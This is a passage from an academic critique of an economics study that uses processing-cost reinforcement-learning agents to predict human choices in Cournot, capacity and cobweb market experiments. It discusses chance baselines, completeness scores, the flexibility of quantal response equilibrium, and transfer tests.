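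*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) explains how to estimate the best achievable loss with a lookup table. For each game or gamble, the table predicts the average or most common response in the training data. This works only with many responses to each problem. In one example, 179 students gave 8,906 valuations of gambles. The naive prediction, a gamble's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.8. Prospect theory, which lets people misjudge probabilities, had 67.4, and the lookup table had 65.6. Prospect theory is therefore 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the table's improvement over the naive prediction. Most of the remaining error came from students valuing the same gamble differently, which no single prediction per gamble could remove.

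Measuring completeness can also correct a misleading comparison. Fudenberg and colleagues tested how well a cognitive hierarchy model predicted the chosen action in games with three actions per player.

| Games | Guessing | Cognitive hierarchy | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 with no strictly dominated action | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| 161 where level-k players miss a much larger joint payoff | 66% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
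| 175 where one action is far better against random play | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The middle columns give the share of wrong predictions. The model made fewer mistakes in the second group than in the first, but only because people in the second group were easier to predict. Compared with the lowest possible error rate for each group, it did equally well in both.

A model's completeness still depends on the loss used to calculate it. In the example with ten subjects, Nash equilibrium is 100% complete by error rate, since no prediction has a lower error rate than the most common choice, while the QRE is only 25% complete. By squared L2 error, the QRE is 72% complete and Nash equilibrium is −105% complete, because Nash equilibrium does worse than guessing. D'Eon and colleagues recommend calculating completeness from a loss that satisfies their first two axioms. Zhu and colleagues' completeness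 scores for two-by-two games partly fit this recommendation, since they average a version based on squared error with one based on explained variation.

Completeness also depends on which problems the experimenters chose, and a high score may come from a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), economic models have come close to completeness on several problems, including predicting the average cooperation rate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Economists have studied all of these problems for decades.

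### The chance baseline in the Cournot markets

Evans and Ganesh do not report how a uniform guess would have scored, but we calculate it below for the Cournot markets from the information they do give.

Subjects could choose 25 outputs, from 8 to 32, and at most a fifth of the choices were at the equilibrium. Suppose that exactly a fifth were, and that the rest were spread evenly over the other 24 outputs, with 3.33% on each. Evans and Ganesh's error is the square root of the squared L2 error divided by the number of actions. For the equilibrium, which puts all the probability on one output, this gives

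(1 − 0.2)² + 24 × 0.0333² = 0.640 + 0.027 = 0.667

√(0.667 / 25) = 0.163

which matches the 0.16 they report for both two and three firms. A uniform guess gives each output 4%, so its error is

(0.2 − 0.04)² + 24 × (0.0333 − 0.04)² = 0.0256 + 0.0011 = 0.0267

√(0.0267 / 25) = 0.033

The calibrated agents had errors of 0.04 with two firms and 0.03 with three.

The real choices were not spread evenly, and other peaks make a uniform guess worse. If 15 and 25 each attracted 10% of the choices, the uniform error would rise to 0.038 and the equilibrium error would still round to 0.16. Other peaks cannot raise the uniform error much further. Let S be the sum of the squared observed shares and x the share at the equilibrium. The squared L2 error is S − 1/25 for the uniform guess and 1 − 2x + S for the equilibrium. If x is at most a fifth, any S that pushed the uniform error above about 0.040 would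 also push the equilibrium error above 0.165, which Evans and Ganesh would have reported as 0.17.

A uniform guess scored between about 0.03 and 0.04 in both games, roughly as well as the calibrated agents. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement, from a uniform guess to perfect prediction, that the agents achieve. Because the scores are rounded, it can only be given as a range. It is at most about 25% with two firms and about 60% with three, and it may be zero or negative in both games.

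By squared L2 error, a uniform guess over 25 actions beats the equilibrium point prediction whenever fewer than 52% of subjects choose the equilibrium action, whatever the other subjects choose. In the Cournot markets, the uniform guess also easily beats the standard MARL agents, whose errors were 0.13 and 0.15. Spreading the probability out in any way would therefore produce most of the fall in error from 0.16 to 0.04. Agents with a uniform prior can always do this, because a large enough processing cost makes them choose at random.

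The agents may still have learned something about the Cournot markets, because their predictions peak at the equilibrium, as people's choices did, while a uniform guess has no peak. But the reported errors are too coarse to show whether that peak improved the score.

### The chance baseline in the other two games

The capacity game is better evidence that the agents predict human play. The bands into which Evans and Ganesh grouped the orders are not known, so the uniform baseline can only be illustrated with an example. If there were ten bands, with half the orders in two of them, 3% in the highest band and the rest spread evenly, the equilibrium error would be 0.33, as reported, and the uniform error would be about 0.08, four times the agents' 0.02. A model has to put the peak in roughly the right place to get an error as low as the agents'.

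The chance baseline for the cobweb market assumes that all six subjects pick their forecasts at random between 0 and 10. Under the supply formula, each producer then supplies 0.8 units on average, with a variance of 0.86. The six producers together supply 4.8 units on average, so the average price is (13.8 − 4.8)/1.5 = 6.0. The variance of the price is 6 × 0.86/1.5² plus the noise variance of 0.25, or about 2.5.

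In the experiment, average prices in the six strongly unstable markets were between 5.78 and 6.07, and the variance averaged about 2.6. Random forecasts therefore reproduce the average and the excess volatility, the two features that Evans and Ganesh highlight in their agents' prices. The subjects earned about twice what random forecasters would have, so they were not guessing, but a distribution of prices does not show this. Without a score for random forecasters, it is unclear how much of the agents' small advantage over equilibrium (0.01 against 0.02) comes from what they learned.

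### What two-fold cross-validation tests

Evans and Ganesh calibrated on half of the choices from a game and tested on the other half to guard against overfitting, which was already unlikely with two parameters and more than a thousand choices. A flexible model with no theory behind it would also pass this test. For example, if the halves were random, copying the shares from the first half of the two-firm data would give an error of about 0.01 on the second half.

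Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish splitting the data into random halves from holding out whole games. Random halves are appropriate for measuring how much of the predictable variation a model captures in the games already studied. Only holding out whole games shows whether a model can extrapolate to a new game, which is why Wright and Leyton-Brown used that test.

The usual justification for cross-validation also assumes that the observations are independent draws, and repeated choices are not. A subject who produced 15 in round 10 is more likely than others to produce 15 in round 11. Partners also respond to each other, and players adjust to earlier rounds in the Cournot data in *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*. Gates and Westcott considered formal significance tests on these data dubious for the same reason.

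The two-firm experiments produced 64 × 25 = 1,600 choices but only 32 independent pairs, each of which made 50 choices. If any two choices from the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction for grouped data divides the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,600 choices are then equivalent to about 148 independent ones. For an output that subjects chose a fifth of the time, the 95% margin of error would be about 6.4 percentage points instead of 2.

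Evans and Ganesh do not say whether they kept each pair's choices in the same half, but their results suggest that they did not. Splitting 1,600 choices at random should make the equilibrium's error vary by about 0.002 from one test to the next, and they report standard deviations of 0.001 with two firms and 0.002 with three. Splitting by pairs would probably have made the error vary more. The small standard deviations therefore probably show how much the error changes when one reshuffles the same subjects' choices, not how much it would change with new subjects.

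The choice of loss also depends on whether the choices are independent. D'Eon and colleagues justify ignoring the order of the choices by assuming that each comes from a different person. In a market that lasts 50 periods, the order of a person's choices shows whether they are learning.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, also points out that even a properly held-out test scores a version of the theory whose parameters were chosen using data from the same experiment. Einsiedler instead draws the parameters from the range considered plausible in earlier studies and fits nothing to the new data. On valuations from the same gambling experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues used, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness this way. Expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, kept 85%, and a rival theory based on disappointment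 kept 3%.

Einsiedler averages the loss over a theory's plausible parameter values, so every badly fitting value counts against the theory. The Bayesian way of judging a theory before fitting it averages the likelihood instead, and a few values that fit very well can dominate that average. Nobody can yet run Einsiedler's test on the processing-cost agents, because their costs have no common unit across games and so there is no plausible range to draw from.

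### Why average ranks say little

Because errors cannot be compared between games, Evans and Ganesh also ranked the three methods in each game and averaged the ranks, giving each Cournot game half weight. The calibrated agents had an average rank of 1, while equilibrium and standard MARL both had an average rank of 2.5.

Ranks don't show how much better one method is than another. The agents came first in the capacity game with an error of 0.02 against 0.33, but an error of 0.32 would also have put them first. The smaller drop in the cobweb market, from 0.02 to 0.01, counts equally in the ranking. Three games are also very few. If three methods were equally good and their order in each game were random, one of them would come first in all three games one time in nine.

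The ranks also depend on which predictors are compared. A uniform guess would have ranked first or second in both Cournot games and moved equilibrium and standard MARL down a place. Completeness would put the games on a common scale and preserve the size of each gain. Calculating it would take only two more numbers per game, the error of a uniform guess and the error from using the shares in one half of the data to predict the other half.

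## What a good fit shows about people and about other games

Evans and Ganesh take the fit between the predicted and observed distributions as evidence that people's reasoning is limited, that the limits differ from person to person, and that these limits explain why prices fluctuate. All three conclusions could be wrong even if the fit were perfect, because different accounts of behaviour can produce the same distribution of choices.

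### A theory that can match any behaviour

Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) rules out almost nothing in a single game if the modeller may choose the distribution of players' errors. QRE assumes that players pick the action with the highest payoff after random errors are added, and the logit formula uses one particular distribution for those errors. If the modeller can choose another, any choice probabilities form a QRE for some set of errors that average zero, as long as none of the probabilities is exactly zero. This is true even if the modeller requires the errors on different actions to be independent, or to have identical distributions. The theorem stops holding only if the modeller requires both.

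The proof is short with two actions, as in the simplified capacity game, where each retailer orders 70 or 100. Ordering 100 earns 19 points more than ordering 70 if the rival orders 70, and 40 points more if the rival orders 100. Suppose 80% of subjects order 70, although it always earns less.

1. The data give the rival's behaviour, so the payoffs are known. Against a rival who orders 70 with probability 0.8, ordering 100 earns 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 40 = 23.2 points more on average.
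2. Let the error on 70 be +30 points with probability 0.8 and −120 points with probability 0.2, which averages zero. Let the error on 100 always be zero.
3. When the error is +30, ordering 70 looks 6.8 points better and the retailer chooses it. When the error is −120, the retailer orders 100. The retailer therefore orders 70 exactly 80% of the time.
4. Both retailers behave this way, so each one's expectation about the other is correct, and the result is a QRE.

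The same method works for any observed share. The favourable error only has to be larger than the payoff gap, and a rarer or larger unfavourable error brings the average back to zero. The two errors can also have identical distributions. Both can be spread evenly between −75 and 75 and linked so that the error on 70 is 30 points above the error on 100 with probability 0.8 and 120 points below it otherwise. The differences between the errors, and therefore the choices, are the same as before.

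Haile and colleagues do not regard this as a criticism of QRE. They argue that a good fit supports the theory only as far as the extra assumptions about errors rule out some behaviour. The logit assumption rules out the example, because a logit QRE always gives the better action at least half the probability. But by varying the processing cost λ, it can match any share of 100 from one half upwards. In a game with three actions, two numbers describe a player's behaviour, and a logit QRE usually has to lie on a curve through the possible pairs, which is a much tighter restriction.

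Even then, the logit assumption can allow a wide range of outcomes. In one three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper, each player has an action that becomes unattractive as soon as the opponent might make a mistake. When λ is low enough, players almost never choose that action, and logit QREs exist for nearly any split of the remaining probability between the other two actions that gives the equilibrium action at least half. Haile and colleagues therefore advise researchers to simulate the range of outcomes a model allows in a particular game before judging the model's fit.

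A stronger test keeps the errors the same from one game to the next, because a researcher who may choose new errors for each game can never make a wrong prediction. If the experimenters doubled every payoff in the example, ordering 100 would earn at least 38 points more than ordering 70, whatever the rival did. That is more than the favourable error of 30, so the model with the same errors would predict that nobody orders 70.

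Many studies change the error distribution by estimating a new λ for each treatment. When researchers have kept the distribution fixed, the results have varied. A single distribution reproduced how people's choices changed with the bonus in the traveller's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a fixed distribution in auctions and rejected it, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that one did poorly across the games they analysed.

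Haile and colleagues also derived a test that needs no formula for the errors. For two games with the same actions but different payoffs, the researcher ranks the actions by how much their expected payoff rose from the first game to the second, relative to the average action. If the errors have the same distribution in both games, the total share of players who choose the top k actions in this ranking cannot fall, for any k.

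### What a free prior allows

A learning agent with a uniform prior and a full KL penalty plays a logit response, so the theorem does not apply to it. With a free prior, the modeller gets all the flexibility back. A large λ is not even necessary. For any λ above zero and any observed probabilities π, the prior

q(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−U(a)/λ)

makes the agent choose exactly π. If 80% of retailers order 70 in the simplified capacity game, a λ of 10 points with a prior of 97.6% on 70 explains the data perfectly. So does a λ of 40 with a prior of 87.7%, or a λ of 400 with a prior of 80.9%. The data cannot tell a careful retailer with a very strong habit from a careless one with a milder habit.

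This does not affect the errors that Evans and Ganesh report, because those are based on uniform priors. Their round-number prior for the Cournot market is also much less flexible than an unrestricted one. An unrestricted prior over 25 outputs has 24 free parameters, as many as the histogram it is fitted to. A prior that raises the probability of five round numbers by the same factor has only one, besides the choice of which numbers to favour.

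Experimenters could measure the prior separately from the market data by paying subjects a flat amount to choose a number from 8 to 32. An agent whose payoff is the same for every action follows its prior exactly, whatever its λ, so these choices would give an estimate of the prior. This assumes that people bring the same habits to a task where their choice doesn't affect their pay.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes a score called restrictiveness, which measures a model's flexibility directly. The researcher generates random behaviour, fits the model to it, and divides the average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline does. Prospect theory, which was 95% complete on valuations of gambles with two outcomes, scores 0.28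 on such gambles, so much of its success there may come from flexibility. The theory rules out more behaviour when gambles have more outcomes, so a good fit to those gambles would be better evidence for it.

Evans and Ganesh could calculate this score without new experiments or training, because they already have 37 trained populations for each game. They would only need to check how closely the best of them matches randomly generated histograms. An agent with a free prior would score 0.

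### Noise or differences between people

Suppose that half the choices in a two-firm Cournot experiment are 15 and half are 25. Every subject might choose between them at random with equal probability in each round, or half the subjects might always produce 15 and the other half always 25. Both explanations give the same pooled histogram, so we cannot tell from it whether subjects choose randomly or differ from one another.

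Repeated choices by the same person can show whether that person tosses a coin or has a fixed output. Someone with a fixed output would make the same choice every time, but a coin-tosser would make the same choice ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. Ten rounds per subject would therefore be plenty.

The same comparison works when people differ in processing cost, λ. With payoffs of 10 and 8, a population split equally between λ = 0.5 and λ = 20 chooses the worse action 25% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone has λ = 1.8. If each person makes two independent choices, both will be the worse action 6% of the time in the uniform population and 11% in the mixed one.

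Evans and Ganesh calibrated on pooled histograms. These contain some information about heterogeneity if each person's errors follow a known formula such as logit, because a mixture of careful and careless agents has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a single logit curve. But Haile and colleagues' theorem shows that if one person's errors can have any distribution, identical people can produce the same peak and tails.

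Individual data are hard to interpret because people tend to repeat their last move, so a subject who picked an output at random in round 1 and stuck with it would look like a fixed type. Subjects in a fixed pair also respond to each other. Chen, Su and Zhao's capacity experiment is better suited to identifying types because its students met a new random partner in every round. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer's experiment is better still because its students each played many different games once, and a student with a high processing cost should make costly mistakes in all of them.

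Even a stable difference between people may not reflect a difference in processing cost. In a model that counts only money, Holt's subject who gave up a penny to hold down a rival's profits would look slightly careless. The direction of the mistakes would help distinguish spite from carelessness. Careless players should err in both directions when the losses are equal, and less often when the stakes rise, whereas a spiteful player errs in whichever direction hurts the rival.

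In the cobweb market, six people who forecast different prices might seem to be clear evidence of heterogeneity. Hommes and Lux (2008), in *Individual Expectations and Aggregate Behavior in Learning to Forecast Experiments*, reproduced such differences with six simulated forecasters who all had the same settings. Each forecaster kept ten rules of the form

forecast = α + β · (last price − α)

where α is a typical price and β is how far the forecaster expects a deviation from it to persist. After every period, a genetic algorithm copied the rules that would have earned most, recombined parts of them, and made occasional random changes called mutations. It admitted a new rule only if that rule would have earned at least as much as the rules it came from.

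The forecasters came to disagree through chance and experience, so different forecasts do not require different abilities. Their disagreement shrank quickly in the stable markets and slowly in the strongly unstable ones, much as it did among the human subjects.

### Carrying a setting from one game to another

Evans and Ganesh fitted μ and σ separately in each game, so their results show that some setting works in each, but not that the setting could have been predicted in advance. In a transfer test, the researcher calibrates μ and σ in one game, retrains the agents in a second game with those values, and compares the agents' choices with human choices there. Interpreting the result also requires the error after recalibrating in the second game and the error of a uniform guess.

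*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) develops a general version of this test. It calibrates a model on one dataset, measures the error on another, repeats this for many pairs, and uses the results to forecast the error on a dataset that hasn't been collected yet. For choices between gambles, economic models transferred more reliably than two black-box machine-learning methods. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the black boxes predicted better within a dataset, but the economic models predicted better when the new dataset contained different gambles. Agents with two interpretable parameters might share this advantage, but nobody has tested them this way.

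How well a model fits also depends on which games are tested. The same review describes how Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to find games in which level-1 reasoning would predict badly. The level-1 model had done very well on existing experiments, but it failed when people played the new games. People's choices in the new games were not random, and another model explained them better.

The three cobweb treatments would make a good first transfer test for the processing-cost agents. They differed only in the steepness of the supply curve, so λ would have the same units in all three. Evans and Ganesh used only the strongly unstable treatment, as did Evans and colleagues for ADAGE.

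The table shows why the other two would help. It gives the variance of prices over 50 periods, averaged across markets. The random forecasters pick any price from 0 to 10 with equal probability. The last column gives Hommes and Lux's results for mutation rates from 1% to 5%, with the same range of settings in every market.

| Market | Equilibrium | Random forecasts | People | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
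| Stable, 6 forecasters | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Unstable, 6 forecasters | 0.25 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Strongly unstable, 6 forecasters | 0.25 | 2.54 | 2.62 | 1.49–2.04 |
| Strongly unstable, 12 forecasters | 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.78 | 1.00–1.29 |

Random forecasts match people almost perfectly only in the market that Evans and Ganesh used. In the other two markets with six forecasters, random forecasts give more than twice the human variance. If the calibrated agents reproduced volatility in Evans and Ganesh's market only because a high processing cost made them nearly random, they would fail to match people in the stable market.

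Random guessing would also show up in the forecasts themselves. In the strongly unstable market, the average forecast of a group of six had a variance of 0.43 from one period to the next, compared with 1.39 if the forecasts had been random.

The last row is a different kind of transfer test, based on an experiment by van de Velden with larger groups. Total supply was scaled to keep the equilibrium the same. If forecasters made independent errors, doubling the group would halve the excess variance (the part above 0.25). Among people it fell by only about a third, from 2.37 to 1.53. Their errors must have been somewhat correlated, probably because everyone in a market saw the same past prices. A model in which people differ only by independent noise would not reproduce this correlation.

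The genetic algorithm gets the order of the markets right and comes close in the two calmer ones, although it produces too little volatility in all of them. The human data helped the fit, because Hommes and Lux started each run from the human forecasts and prices of the first two periods and knew the results of all three treatments when they chose the form of the rules. Without β, simulated prices in the strongly unstable market zigzagged regularly, unlike the human prices.

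They had less success with reinforcement learning. When they gave simple reinforcement learners the same kind of forecasting rules, prices were too volatile even in the stable market and moved in pronounced cycles. These learners were much cruder than agents trained with PPO, but the result shows that the calmer treatments can be used to reject a learning model. Anufriev and Hommes later used a genetic-algorithm model to explain behaviour in four experimental settings, and it improved forecasts both one period and 50 periods ahead.

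### Training time and experimental time

Evans and Ganesh trained their agents for 500 iterations, each with a new batch of simulated rounds. Even with only 100 rounds per batch, an agent would have practised for 50,000 rounds, whereas Fouraker and Siegel's subjects played 25. Round 10 of training therefore does not correspond to round 10 of an experiment. The trained agent is an experienced player, so its processing cost has to account for the subjects' inexperience as well as their limited reasoning.

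Hommes and Lux's simulations show how much practice can matter. Their simulated forecasters learned while they played for 50 periods, as the human subjects did. Hommes and Lux also let the strongly unstable market run for 10,000 periods and then measured the next 50,000. The variance of prices fell from 1.49 in the short run to 0.43 in the long run at the lowest mutation rate, and from 2.04 to 1.27 at the highest. The agents and the market were the same in both runs, so a researcher who compared only the long run with the experiment would have concluded that the model could not explain the volatility.

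People's behaviour also changed during the experiment. In Hommes and colleagues' strongly unstable markets, the average variance was 3.5 in the first 25 periods and 1.8 in the last 25. The variance fell in five of the six markets and rose from 1.44 to 1.75 in the sixth. Average earnings were 44% higher in the second half. The variance also fell in the other treatments, from 0.84 to 0.44 in the unstable one and from 0.41 to 0.31 in the stable one.

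A population of agents that produced a variance of 2.6 in both halves would match the variance of the whole experiment but not of either half. An agent with a frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. The producers in ADAGE observe the latest price and the average of past prices, so their forecasts can change as the market goes on. But they have already finished learning, so there is no reason for their forecasts to change in the same way as a beginner's.

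One possible repair is to lower each agent's λ over the rounds, since subjects often come closer to equilibrium with practice. This would be easy to program because the shared network already takes λ as an input, but the agents would have to train against a population whose λ was also falling. The speed of the decline would be a third parameter, which a researcher could fit in the strongly unstable market and then test on the smaller falls in the other two. Alternatively, the agents could start from a reasonable model of a beginner and keep learning during the simulated experiment, as they do in the genetic algorithm.

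### What learning agents could offer

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer learning agents for two practical reasons. Evans and Ganesh argue that agents can learn in settings where an equilibrium is too hard to compute, such as when players do not know each other's processing costs. Agents can also adapt to new rules through more simulation, without new human data.

The evidence for the first advantage is weak so far, because all the games in which Evans and Ganesh compared their agents with people have equilibria that can be found with algebra. Their success in those games is little evidence that the agents would predict behaviour in games without a known solution. To support the claim, they would need human data from a larger game, and the 12-person cobweb market would be a small step in that direction. In games where nobody can compute an equilibrium, the agents would still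 have to beat simple predictions, such as a uniform guess or a repeat of the last choice.

ADAGE provides the evidence for the second advantage. Evans and colleagues let the agents observe information about the rules, so a single policy can cover many versions of the rules. In a simulated economy, households saw the tax rates set by a government agent and adjusted how much they worked and saved. The taxes the government agent learned raised total welfare above its level without taxes.

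Evans and colleagues also simulated a market with room for a limited number of traders. Traders lost money if they entered an overcrowded market, and paid a tax when they switched between entering and staying out. The tax reduced the standard deviation of the number of entrants in seven of nine market sizes, and reduced another measure of volatility in six. These results show that the agents adapt, but Evans and colleagues did not compare either simulation with human behaviour.

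The market-entry game would be easy to run with people. Subjects would first play without the tax, and the researcher would calibrate μ and σ on their choices. Before any subject played with the tax, the researcher would retrain the agents with the same μ and σ and publish their prediction. That prediction should be more accurate than the Nash equilibrium and the assumption that behaviour stays the same. The researcher should also compare the agents with a QRE that keeps the λ estimated before the tax, because that model also responds to new payoffs and, in a game this small, takes much less computation.

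This test would also show whether processing costs stay the same when the rules change. Lucas's objection to fixed behavioural rules could also apply to μ and σ. Zhu and colleagues found that people choose more noisily in more complex games, and a tax on switching gives a trader one more thing to work out. If the best-fitting processing cost were higher under the tax, the agents would have to be refitted to new human data.
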